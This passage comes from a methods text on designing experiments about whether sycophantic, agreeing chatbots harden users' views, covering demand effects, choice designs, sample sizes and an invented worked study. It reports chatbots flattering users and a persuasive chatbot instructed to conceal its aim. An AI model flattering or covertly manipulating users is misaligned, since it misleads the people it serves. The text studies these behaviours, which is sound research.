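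The method also assumes that a chatbot affects a person the same way whether they picked it or researchers assigned it. This could easily be false. People may trust a chatbot more because they picked it, or resent being assigned one they would have avoided. In that case, the 1.1 points would include the effect of choosing as well as the effect of the chatbot.

Participants must also stay in the study whichever arm they are assigned to. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) applies the three arms to loans, and its results are valid only if borrowers don't avoid the branch on days when it offers a contract they dislike. A chatbot study would have the same problem if participants quit when they got a challenging chatbot.

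### When people say one thing and choose another

This arithmetic no longer works if the study adds a challenging chatbot. People who turn down the agreeing chatbot now split between the other two, so the free-choice arm differs from the assigned-neutral arm both because some people use the agreeing chatbot and because others use the challenging one. Knox and colleagues deal with this by first asking everyone which option they would prefer. After some unrelated questions, they randomly assign people either to a free choice or to a particular option.

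In a cheaper design, researchers ask people which chatbot they would prefer, then assign everyone at random rather than letting anyone choose. They look separately at the people who said they would prefer the agreeing chatbot. Arceneaux, Johnson and Murphy did this with partisan news in 2012. The design works only if people who say they would choose an option respond, on average, like people who actually choose it.

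Knox and colleagues tested this with 3,023 Americans, who saw clips from political or entertainment programmes. When given a free choice, most people picked what they had earlier said they preferred: 91% for entertainment, 83% for news from their own side and 78% for news from the other side. Among people who chose news from their own side, those who had asked for it earlier rated it 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those who had switched from entertainment rated it 0.60.

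An invented example shows how much it can matter who chooses the agreeing chatbot. Given a free choice, 55% of people pick the agreeing chatbot, 25% the neutral one and 20% the challenging one. Afterwards, 90% of those who picked the agreeing chatbot say they are very sure of their view, as do 60% of those who picked the neutral one. Among people assigned the neutral chatbot, 70% say this.

To find the effect of agreement on the people who would pick it, we need to know what percentage of them would have been very sure after a neutral chat. If this is *x*, and *z* is the same percentage for people who would pick the challenging chatbot, then:

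0.55x + 0.25 × 60 + 0.20z = 70

Nobody observes *z*, but it must lie between 0 and 100, so *x* must lie between 64 and 100. The effect of agreement on these people, 90 − *x*, could therefore be anything from −10 to +26 percentage points.

The preferences people stated at the start can narrow this range. Suppose that in the assigned-neutral arm, 80% of people who had said they would prefer the agreeing chatbot are very sure of their view. The researchers can then decide how far from 80% the figure might be for people who would actually choose that chatbot.

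| Largest difference the researchers allow | Effect on people who would choose the agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | +10 |
| 5 percentage points | +5 to +15 |
| 10 percentage points | 0 to +20 |
| No limit | −10 to +26 |

For a reader who thinks a 10-point difference is plausible, this study doesn't show that agreement made its users more certain. Some of Knox and colleagues' results were more fragile than this. Even people who said they wanted to watch news from the other side seemed to come away with a slightly worse opinion of it than of entertainment, but that result lost statistical significance once the researchers allowed for a difference of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

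People may also answer carelessly. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) points out that participants have no incentive to report their true preference when it doesn't affect what they receive. The experiment in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) gave participants such an incentive. They said which information about COVID-19 vaccines they wanted, and the researchers then randomly gave some of them what they had asked for and others something else.

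### Asking for a price

Whether someone would choose the agreeing chatbot depends on the alternative. Suppose people are split into three equal groups by how keen they are on the agreeing chatbot, and it moves the keenest third by 2 points, the middle third by 8 and the least keen third by 2. If the alternative is attractive, only the keenest third will choose the agreeing chatbot, and it will seem to affect them less than the others (2 points against an average of 5). If the alternative is dull, the middle third will choose it too, and the pattern will reverse (an average of 5 points against 2).

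In *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, Srinivasan (2025) makes this criticism and proposes asking people to name a price instead. He asked Americans for the smallest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement, using the kind of random draw that set the price of Dana's pottery class. Of the 883 people he recruited, 823 asked for no more than the draw offered. He randomly assigned those 823 to an advertisement for gun control, one against it, or one about texting while driving.

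On average, the advertisement for gun control had no clear effect on how highly people ranked gun laws among five political issues. Among the third of people most willing to watch it, the advertisement raised gun laws by 0.33 places. That result was only just statistically significant (95% interval 0.01 to 0.66), so it is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about advertising.

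Srinivasan calculates that, under simplifying assumptions, his design needs a third as many people as a free-choice design to estimate effects for two groups. But it can't cover people who ask for more money than the draw offers, who may be the ones who most dislike the treatment. A low price for using a chatbot might also mean only that someone enjoys chatting or needs the money. Researchers could ask people for separate prices for the agreeing and neutral chatbots, but this would reveal what the study is comparing. Srinivasan also notes that there is little direct evidence on whether choices in the lab predict choices outside it, which is a problem for every design here.

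### Which chatbot people choose

Three teams have studied whether people want a chatbot that agrees with them, and their results seem to conflict.

| Study | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots | 54.6% picked the agreeing one |
| *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* | Agreeing and challenging chatbots | People preferred and chose the agreeing one |
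| Conlon and Schwardmann | The chatbot they had just used and a different one | Slightly fewer people kept the more sycophantic one than the ordinary one |

In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people described a personal problem and exchanged three turns with each chatbot. The chatbots had neutral labels and came in random order. Participants then said which one they would most want to keep talking to. If they had no preference, about a third would have picked each. The 54.6% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

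People who picked the agreeing chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people also preferred a chatbot that agreed with them, but the alternative was one that challenged their beliefs. They may have wanted agreement, or only to avoid an argument. A neutral option is needed to tell these motives apart.

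After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. Participants knew that chatbots might differ in style, and the researchers acted on one of these choices for 1% of them. About 65% of answers favored the same chatbot. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower after the more sycophantic chatbot than after the ordinary one, but this difference was only marginally significant. People also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

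These results are compatible, because Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already favoured the user's side. People may like agreement up to a point and dislike more of it, so they could choose an agreeing chatbot over a neutral one and still see no benefit in a more flattering version of the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann make the same point, and suggest that companies may already have found the level of agreement users like best.

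The topic of conversation may matter too, since feeling understood is probably more important to someone with a failing friendship than to someone dividing $3. Familiarity with the chatbots may also matter. People answering Conlon and Schwardmann's question compared a chatbot they knew with one they might never have used, whereas Ibrahim's participants had tried all three. An experiment could test both explanations by letting people try a neutral, an ordinary and a very agreeable chatbot on personal problems and on small decisions about money.

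Conlon and Schwardmann also studied which questions people bring to a chatbot. Before each decision except the last, they asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that decision or a later one. They again acted on the answers of only 1% of participants and assigned chats at random for the rest. This let them estimate the chatbot's effect separately for decisions where people wanted a chat and those where they didn't.

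The chatbot did not push choices apart in the decisions where people wanted its advice, and if anything brought them closer together. People asked for it more often when a decision was complex or had a correct answer, and less often when it was a moral one. But everyone had to use a fixed number of chats. Someone with unlimited free access might also bring questions they have already settled, just to hear that they are right.

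Frequent users did not seem more vulnerable either. The ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together among those who used AI tools at least weekly than among the rest (*p* = 0.02). Because the researchers assigned chats at random within both groups, this difference doesn't come from frequent users already having different views. It could still come from something else about frequent users, such as knowing how to get useful information out of a chatbot.

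## Detecting answers shaped by the study itself

Participants who are randomly assigned to a chatbot still know they are in a study, and this can affect their answers. Suppose Ben rates his support for the congestion charge at 70, then explains his reasons to a chatbot, which replies that he has clearly thought hard about the issue. When he sees the same question ten minutes later, he can easily guess that the researchers want to know whether his answer has changed, and he may wonder which answer would help them. If he now answers 76, some of the 6-point increase may come from the chatbot, and some may be a *demand effect*, meaning a change caused by his guess about what the researchers want.

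Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, because the treatment itself can cause them (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019, *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*). If everyone adds 3 points to please the researchers, the difference between the groups stays the same. But if people add 3 points after an agreeing chat and nothing after a neutral one, the difference will include 3 points of support that people don't actually feel.

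### Which way the artifacts push

Besides leading participants to guess the hypothesis, a study can affect its own results in other ways. Most of these effects can make views appear to harden or hide real hardening, depending on the design.

| Artifact | How it can create apparent hardening | How it can hide hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the hypothesis | People think the study should show that AI makes users surer, and answer accordingly | People think the study is testing whether AI can manipulate them, and keep their answers steady |
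| Wanting to seem consistent | People stick to an earlier rating after a counterargument | People repeat their first rating after the chat, although they feel surer |
| Courtesy towards the chatbot | People say they are surer because the chatbot tried to help | People politely concede a point to the AI that delivers the counterargument |
| Changed use of the scale | After hearing only feeble objections, people call the same view "strong" | After hearing about people who want to ban cars, people call the same view "moderate" |
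| Survey answers written with AI help | An AI tool fills in the ratings, so the counterargument moves nothing | The first chat moves nothing either |

When researchers compare ratings after an agreeing chat and a neutral one, participants' courtesy probably makes the effect of agreement look larger than it is, because the agreeing chatbot was nicer to them. Their desire to be consistent probably makes the effect look smaller by keeping both groups near their first answers. Answers generated by AI tools also make it look smaller, since a tool that never saw the chat will answer in much the same way for both groups.

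Courtesy is a bigger problem when a study includes a chatbot that challenges people's views. Some people may soften their stated views out of politeness, which would make the group whose chatbot agreed with them look firmer by comparison, even if agreement had no effect.

A change in how participants use the scale is harder to notice, because they may be answering honestly. Ben might give 70 before the chat and 62 after because he has just learned how far some campaigners would go. His support is the same, but "strong support" now means something more drastic to him. Concrete questions help, such as whether he would vote for a charge of £8 a day.

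### Procedures that reduce the problem

One remedy is to separate the first rating from the chat. Researchers can ask about the congestion charge in a general survey a week earlier, with a different title and layout, and then invite the same people to what looks like a separate study. Participants will find it harder to remember their exact answers and will have less reason to connect the two surveys. However, some people won't return, and others will have changed their minds in the meantime.

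Researchers can also hide the outcome by putting the four questions about the charge among twenty about buses, parks and libraries, and describing the study as research on city life. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, describe similar precautions in political science. One researcher studying racial attitudes told participants that the study was about "people and places in the news". Researchers in another study surveyed the same people several times but asked a key question only in the last survey, so that participants wouldn't feel they had to hold a stable opinion. Hiding the purpose works less well when participants have just spent ten minutes discussing the charge with a chatbot.

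#### Testing the effect of the first question

To find out whether the first rating affects the second, researchers can ask only a random half of the sample for a first rating. Suppose that among people who gave a first rating, certainty is 3 points higher after the agreeing chat than after the neutral one, and among people who did not, it is 5 points higher. Giving a first rating then seems to have reduced the measured effect by 2 points, perhaps because people wanted to appear consistent. As with H, comparing two differences takes a large sample.

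Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested such pressures and recommended asking people before and after "whenever possible". *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this advice rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers.

Leaving out the first rating also can't remove all the pressure in a study of agreeing chatbots, because Ben has to commit to a view before the chatbot can agree with it. Researchers can at least let him explain his view in the chat instead of choosing a number he will later remember.

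#### Blinding, questions about the purpose, and payment

Participants should know that they will talk to an AI, but they don't need to know that other people will get a different version. The chatbots should have the same name and appearance, and anyone who codes the transcripts should not know which instructions each chatbot had. Designs like Conlon and Schwardmann's, in which each person tries several versions, are worse in this respect because people may notice the difference.

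At the end of the study, researchers can ask participants what they thought it was about, first in their own words and then from a list. If lavish praise makes the purpose easier to guess, excluding participants who guessed correctly would create the same bias as uneven dropout. In surveys with two experiments, Mummolo and Peterson avoided this bias by grouping participants according to whether they had guessed the purpose of the first experiment, then comparing the groups' treatment effects in the second.

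Paying people for their choices discourages pretending, but less than one might hope. De Quidt and colleagues compared real and hypothetical payoffs and found that people responded about equally in both to what they thought the researchers wanted. In a task that paid people for repeatedly pressing two keys, they estimated that being sure the researchers wanted more effort was worth about as much to participants as a 20% rise in pay. A demand effect could therefore still influence how people split $3.

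Studies need separate checks for answers written by AI tools. In *Just the Facts*, the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues began with a test to keep out bots and then had a language model flag written answers that seemed incoherent, careless or AI-generated. Such screening should come before random assignment, as theirs did, so that it can't remove different kinds of people from different groups. This screening can't detect whether someone who wrote their own paragraph later let an AI tool choose their ratings.

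### Putting bounds on demand

These precautions may still leave some demand effect, which researchers cannot observe directly. De Quidt and colleagues therefore add demand on purpose, telling some participants that the researchers expect a higher answer and others that they expect a lower one. If these messages influence people at least as much as any hints in the study itself, the answer people would give without any demand must lie between the two groups' answers.

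Suppose a chatbot study measures certainty from 0 to 100. After the chat but before the final rating, a random third of each group reads "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will report being more certain than they normally would." Another third reads the same sentence with "less certain", and the rest read nothing. The invented averages are:

| Message before the final rating | After the agreeing chat | After the neutral chat |
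|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 64 |
| "More certain" | 69 | 65 |
| "Less certain" | 67 | 63 |

The ordinary estimate of the effect of agreement is 68 − 64 = 4 points. The lower bound is the effect if demand has exaggerated it as much as it plausibly could. It comes from comparing agreeing-chat users who read "less certain" with neutral-chat users who read "more certain", which gives 67 − 65 = 2. The opposite comparison gives the upper bound, 69 − 63 = 6. Agreement therefore raises certainty by 2 to 6 points, before allowing for sampling error, so demand can't explain the whole effect.

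The same method gives bounds for H, the measure of resistance, but the range is wider because H compares four groups. If H is +6 and each message moves each group by 1 point, the bounds are +2 and +10. The full design would need twelve groups, so researchers might prefer to send the messages to only some of the groups and use the results as a rough guide.

#### How much the messages move people

De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on eleven standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, with about 19,000 participants. They used a weak message like the one above and a strong one that began "You will do us a favor if you...". On average, the responses of people asked for more and people asked for less differed by 0.13 standard deviations with the weak messages and 0.6 with the strong ones.

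In the key-pressing task, paying people raised their effort by about 0.7 standard deviations. The range for this effect was 0.67 to 0.75 with the weak messages and 0.23 to 1.21 with the strong ones. Even the wider range excludes zero, so demand can't explain why pay increased effort.

The effects of agreeing chatbots may not be large enough to pass the stronger test. If certainty has a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of 0.6 standard deviations is 12 points. An estimated effect of 4 points would then have bounds of roughly −8 and +16, which are too wide to show even the direction of the effect. The weak messages would give a range of about 1.4 to 6.6, but researchers would need to argue that these messages are at least as strong a hint as participants get from the study itself. A single sentence about expected results may well be a clearer hint than most studies contain, but it is less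 clearly a stronger one than ten minutes with a chatbot that keeps telling Ben he is right.

The method also fails if too many people do the opposite of what they think the researchers want. In one of the experiments, people did a task before and after reading a strong message. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move, and only 5% moved the other way. Defiance might be more common in politics. Someone who reads that researchers expect people like him to become more certain about gun control could take it as an accusation.

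In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could create a false result by using strong messages to push two groups in opposite directions. In four well-known economic comparisons, with participants from a laboratory and two online platforms, the messages neither eliminated nor reversed the expected difference. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. The differences in well-known comparisons tend to be large, though, so these findings are less reassuring about a difference of 3 or 4 points out of 100.

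### Revealing the hypothesis in surveys

Mummolo and Peterson tested demand effects in online surveys similar to many chatbot studies. They repeated five experiments from political science, with more than 12,000 respondents in total. In one, people read a news article that either did or did not stress free speech, then decided whether to allow a rally by a white supremacist group. In another, people chose between news stories from outlets that favoured or opposed their party.

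Some respondents first learned what the researchers expected to find. In two experiments, some read that the researchers expected one result, and others read that the researchers expected the opposite. If demand effects were common, the treatment effect in each group should have moved towards the result that group had read about.

Mummolo and Peterson found that revealing the hypothesis to participants had no reliable effect on the results, although it made them more likely to identify the hypothesis later. They then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. It produced no such change among respondents from a commercial survey panel.

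So some people can produce the expected result when paid to, but they don't seem to do so for free. Another possibility is that many respondents never took in the message. A few minutes after reading the hypothesis, a sizeable share couldn't pick it from a list. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses this explanation and attributes it to Sood. People who aren't reading the survey can't adjust their answers to please the researchers, but they may not be responding to the treatment either.

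#### Does this carry over to a live chat?

Mummolo and Peterson give several reasons why online surveys should be fairly safe from answers shaped by the study itself. Participants don't meet a researcher whose tone or expression might reveal the hoped-for result. The experiment is usually a small part of a longer questionnaire, and each participant sees only one version of the experiment.

The last of these still holds in most chatbot studies, but the others are weaker. The conversation is the focus of the study, and participants have to pay enough attention to reply. The chatbot also reacts to each message, and its approval may cue participants much as a researcher's smile does in a laboratory. But people may feel no need to please software.

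Exaggerated answers are also a bigger problem when the effect being measured is small. A third of respondents who had not read the hypothesis identified it correctly, about twice as many as random guessing would produce. Mummolo and Peterson estimated that if these people had exaggerated their answers by the most the data gave reason to suspect, a typical treatment effect would have risen from 18 to 21 percentage points. That would rarely change a conclusion in political science, though Mummolo and Peterson make an exception for studies of very small effects. Three points is about as large as the whole rise in extremity that Rathje and colleagues found after people talked to a chatbot that agreed with them.

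### When people know what the chatbot is trying to do

Telling participants the chatbot's aim seems like a simple test for demand effects. If people changed their answers only because they had guessed the aim, stating it should make them change more. Two experiments published in 2026 disclosed the aim in live conversations, although neither was designed to measure demand effects.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A third saw no label. Another third saw a card and a banner saying that they were talking to an AI. The rest saw the same label with a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and its actual instructions, which included hiding its aim. The software running the chatbot had no information about which version each person had seen.

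| What people saw | Average move towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 |

Disclosing the intent cut persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The label alone made no material difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. This is unsurprising, because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

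The drop is evidence against the idea that people moved mainly to oblige the researchers. If they had, a plain statement of the chatbot's goal should have increased the movement. But the researchers' goal might have differed from the chatbot's, and a participant could have read the statement as a hint that a good subject would resist. In that case, demand would explain part of the drop.

The warning also changed how people approached the conversation. They reported looking for more flaws in the chatbot's arguments, found it more manipulative and liked it less. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0). Because the chatbot was responding to those messages, the two groups may not have read the same arguments, even though it had the same instructions for both.

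Costello and colleagues told 132 participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard dialogue. After adjusting for starting belief, the effect was an estimated 1.8 points smaller, with a 95% interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. If the effect had halved, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, it would have been about 5.5 points smaller. That is just inside the interval, but Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that the openly persuasive AI had at least half the standard effect.

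The results may differ because the announcements differed. People who read that a chatbot has orders to conceal its goal have a reason to distrust it that a simple announcement does not give them. People discussing a conspiracy theory could also see that the AI was arguing against them. And the AI could offer strong evidence against false theories, which is less often possible on tax policy.

In either case, a disclosure arm is not a pure test of demand, because awareness can change the treatment. De Quidt and colleagues recognise the same danger in their own method, whose bounds can fail if the message changes the answer people would honestly give. With an agreeing chatbot, that change could be reasonable. If Ben learns that the chatbot would have supported him whatever he said, he should give its agreement less weight. A smaller effect after such a disclosure would show that he had understood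 it, but researchers could not use it to tell whether people without the disclosure had answered honestly.

This is why the bounding messages in the example came after the chat. At that point they can influence how people report their views, but not what people say to the chatbot or how they weigh its replies. The messages also describe what the researchers expect and leave out how the chatbot works. But they miss any demand effect within the conversation, as when someone argues half-heartedly because he thinks the researchers want him to agree.

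### Clues in the agreeing-chatbot studies

Existing results help to judge how far demand could explain the effects of agreeing chatbots. Rathje and colleagues found no difference in how extreme people's views were after talking to agreeing or challenging chatbots that gave no facts. If people had been playing the part of someone who becomes more extreme when praised, validation alone should have been enough to prompt more extreme answers. In the conspiracy experiments, too, the AI had much less effect without facts. These comparisons suggest that factual content mattered more than the chatbot's obvious aim, though people may also find it easier to play along when they have facts to justify it.

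In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, most experts predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push participants' choices apart, but the choices moved closer together. This is evidence against a strong demand effect only if participants expected what the experts did, because those who wanted to help the researchers would then have moved apart. Participants may instead have expected a chatbot to make people more moderate.

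Cheng and colleagues found that affirmed users felt more in the right, but the study itself could more easily have shaped this result. People rated themselves straight after a chatbot had approved or condemned their behaviour, so an honest change of mind would look the same as deference to the chatbot's verdict. Asking again a week later, in a survey that doesn't mention the chatbot, would help separate the two.

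## Putting the measures into one study and reading the result

Researchers can combine these measures in one study of whether talking with an agreeing chatbot hardens people's views. The study described here and its results are invented.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers preregister the study, which means publishing a dated plan of its hypotheses, outcomes and analysis. The plan has to define agreement because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, researchers have used "sycophancy" for several things, including accepting false claims, endorsing what someone did in a quarrel and failing to question how a user frames a problem. In this study, the agreeing chatbot tells people they are right and gives them true facts that support their side. Combining the two gives agreement a fair chance of having an effect.

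| Part of the study | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political issue | The congestion charge | People disagree about it, and researchers can check some of the facts |
| Everyday preference | A cookery or a pottery class | Few people's identity depends on it, and researchers can provide the class |
| Chatbots | Agreeing and neutral, with the same model, name and tone | Agreement should be the main difference between them |
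| Control | No chat | It shows whether the neutral chatbot loosened people's views |
| Primary outcome | H for the congestion charge | It tests directly whether the view has become harder to change |
| Secondary outcomes | Position on the charge, certainty that the original side is right, factual knowledge, rating of the preferred class, and price of switching classes | They help to separate hardening from persuasion, learning and polite answers |
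| Exclusions | People who fail attention checks or start within 10 points of the midpoint | Careless answers add error, and people near the midpoint have little view to harden |

In the first survey, participants answer questions about city life, including four about the charge. They also give the main reason for their view and say which class they prefer. A week later, the researchers randomly assign everyone who returns and passes the checks to a group. People who don't return are never assigned, so losing them can't make the groups differ.

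The chatbot groups then discuss the charge with their chatbot for ten minutes, while the no-chat group goes straight to the next step. Half of each group reads a counterargument, and the other half reads a text of the same length on another subject. Everyone rates the charge again and answers ten factual questions about it. The chatbot groups then discuss the two classes with the same chatbot, and everyone rates the classes and names a price for switching.

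A month later, the researchers give the counterargument to a random half of the people who have not yet read it, which provides a second, less precise value of H. The first survey also asks which chatbot people would prefer, and a pilot includes the messages that bound demand effects.

### Making the counterargument strong enough

A language model writes each person's counterargument based on the reason they gave in the first survey, and the neutral chatbot has instructions not to raise the same objection.

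In the pilot, these counterarguments have to move people by at least 10 points after a neutral chat, because weaker ones would leave too little movement for the chatbot's agreement to reduce.

Ten points is ambitious for a political issue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot achieved it in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, but it had several turns, and they had chosen policies on which an earlier study had found large effects. If a single message proves too weak, the researchers could use a short dialogue, though people would then hear somewhat different attacks.

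### How many people the study needs

The usual formula for comparing the averages of two groups, which Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, use as their starting point, is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here *n* is the number of people per group, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference the study should detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ. For a difference of 0.2 SD, n = 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 392 people per group and 784 in total.

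Estimating H takes more people because H combines four averages. Each average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between two has a variance of 2σ²/n and H has a variance of 4σ²/n. Detecting an H of 0.2 SD therefore takes about 784 people in each of the four cells, or 3,136 in total.

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives the same algebra in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). An interaction is a difference between two effects, such as H. The 16 comes from assuming that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Halving the effect requires four times as many people, and taking a difference of differences requires four times as many again.

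A study that is too small can also overstate the effect when it finds one. Suppose researchers recruit only the 784 people they would need for a simple comparison and put 196 in each cell. The standard error of H is then 2/√196, or 0.14 SD, and their chance of detecting a true H of 0.2 SD is only about 29%. An estimate has to exceed 0.28 SD to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction will be at least 40% too large.

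#### Using the first survey

Adjusting for the first survey's ratings reduces these sample sizes because those ratings account for much of the variation in the final ones. Borm and colleagues show that if the two ratings have a correlation of *r*, this adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 0.36, so each cell needs about 283 people, for a total of 1,132. Analyzing the difference between the two ratings instead would require slightly more people, because the factor is 2 − 2r, or 0.40.

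People may become a little more consistent when they answer the same question twice. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested this in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* by running six experiments on 13,163 Americans, with and without a first measurement. The first measurement made the effects slightly smaller, but Jordan and colleagues still recommend it for most studies because it improves precision so much.

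A correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned their study assuming that the first rating would explain 45% of the variance in the last, a correlation of about 0.67. The factor is then 0.55. Researchers should also plan for the possibility that agreement has no effect, since showing that H is close to zero takes more people than detecting an H of 0.2 SD.

| People needed per cell | No first rating | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.67 |
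|---|---|---|---|
| To detect an H of 0.2 SD | 784 | 283 | 431 |
| To show that H is within 0.2 SD of zero, if it is truly zero | 858 | 309 | 472 |

The researchers in the invented study aim for 472 people per cell, the most cautious of the figures that include a first rating. They assign 520 people to each cell and expect about 478 to finish, because about 8% of people in the two disclosure groups of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment left after the policy page. The study has six cells, including two with no chat, so they need 3,120 people.

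### What would count as no effect

A statistically non-significant result doesn't establish that there is no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. The researchers first choose the smallest effect worth acting on. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a positive effect at least that large and one to rule out a negative effect at least that large. If both are significant at the 5% level, they can treat the effect as too small to matter. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive bounds.

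Conlon and Schwardmann estimated that their more sycophantic chatbot changed polarization by −0.033 SD compared with no chat, with a standard error of 0.036 and a 90% interval from −0.092 to +0.026. This effect counts as equivalent to zero with bounds of ±0.1 SD, but not with bounds of ±0.05 SD. A researcher who chose the bounds after seeing the estimate could therefore get either answer.

For the congestion charge, the researchers set the bounds at ±4 points, which is 0.2 SD if the final ratings have a standard deviation of 20. They chose this value because ordinary policy arguments seem to move people by about 2.5 to 4 points, so a chatbot that reduced a counterargument's effect by 4 points would remove as much persuasion as a typical argument achieves. Lakens suggests that researchers with no such reason should use the smallest effect their resources let them detect. That makes a study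 feasible, but it doesn't show that a smaller effect would be harmless. A company with hundreds of millions of users might reasonably want narrower bounds.

### Reading the pattern across measures

The researchers also preregister how they will interpret combinations of results, so that they can't choose the most interesting explanation afterwards.

| Pattern | Most likely reading | Check that could overturn it |
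|---|---|---|
| Position moves towards the person's own side, but the counterargument moves people as far as before | Persuasion without hardening | Repeat the test with a different counterargument, in case this one was unusually good at answering the chatbot's points |
| Certainty rises and factual answers improve | Justified learning | See whether certainty rose just as much among people who got the facts wrong |
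| Certainty rises but resistance doesn't change | People feel surer but are as open to argument as before | Separate people with one-sided and mixed views, because opposite effects could cancel out |
| Resistance rises and is still higher a month later | Hardening | Test whether people still respond to good objections and dismiss bad ones, which would suggest learning |
| People report a stronger preference, but their paid choices don't change | Politeness or a demand effect | See whether the paid measure was precise enough to rule out a change that matters |

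The check on justified learning resembles one in the rule-discovery experiment. Batista and Griffiths planned to compare confidence separately among participants who never found the rule, because those participants couldn't have become more confident by finding the right answer.

If 85% of people return for the test a month later, each cell will have about 200 people and the standard error of H will be about 2 points. The study could then reliably detect only an H of about 6 points or more. Researchers who found hardening on the day would need a new study, with everyone's counterargument delayed by a month, to learn how much of the hardening lasts.

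### An invented result

Suppose 480 people finish in each cell. The high end of the scale is the side each person started on. The average positions, adjusted for the first survey, are as follows.

| Group | Without the counterargument | With the counterargument | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing chatbot | 74.6 | 64.2 | −10.4 |
| Neutral chatbot | 72.0 | 61.0 | −11.0 |
| No chat | 72.3 | 61.1 | −11.2 |

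H is −10.4 − (−11.0) = +0.6 points. The first rating explains 45% of the variance, which leaves a residual variance of 0.55 × 20² = 220. The standard error of H is therefore √(4 × 220 / 480), or 1.35 points.

The difference is not significant in an ordinary test (*p* = 0.66). Its 90% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to +2.8, which is inside the bounds of ±4, so the equivalence test is significant (*p* = 0.006). The counterargument moved the neutral group by 11 points, so agreement probably removed no more than about a quarter of the counterargument's effect. The difference is similar when the comparison is with the no-chat group (+0.8), so there is no sign that the neutral chatbot hid any hardening by changing its users' resistance.

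The researchers then compare the agreeing and neutral groups on the five secondary outcomes. For the three outcomes about the charge, they include only people who didn't read the counterargument.

| Secondary outcome | Agreeing minus neutral | *p* | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the original side is right | +3.1 points | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Position on the charge | +2.6 points | 0.007 | 0.0125 |
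| Rating of the preferred class | +1.5 points | 0.027 | 0.0167 |
| Price of switching classes | +$0.30 | 0.27 | 0.025 |
| Factual questions answered correctly, out of ten | +0.06 | 0.64 | 0.050 |

If agreement had no effect on any of these outcomes, five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. The *Holm correction* deals with this by ordering the *p*-values from smallest to largest and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05 / 5, the next below 0.05 / 4, and so on. Testing stops at the first failure. H has no such correction because it is the only primary outcome.

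The increases in certainty and position remain significant after the correction. The increase in class rating is significant only without the correction, so it is weak evidence that agreement made people like their preferred class more. The result for the price of switching is clearer, because if the researchers had decided in advance that a $1 change would matter, the 90% interval of −$0.15 to +$0.75 would rule out a change that large.

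For the congestion charge, these results match two rows of the table of patterns. The chatbot moved people slightly further towards their own side and made them more certain that this side was right. Their factual answers didn't improve detectably, so there is little sign that they learned more, although ten questions could miss some of what the chatbot taught them. The counterargument still moved them about as far as it moved everyone else. One conversation with this chatbot therefore caused persuasion and greater certainty, but not enough hardening to act on.

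The check for mixed views could change this verdict. Suppose H is +5 among the 60% of people who see only advantages or only disadvantages in the charge, and −6 among the 40% who see both. The average is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = +0.6, the same as the figure in the study. The chatbot would then have hardened the views of most participants by more than the researchers' threshold. The researchers should preregister this comparison too, but it needs a larger sample because each subgroup has fewer people and the test compares two values of H.

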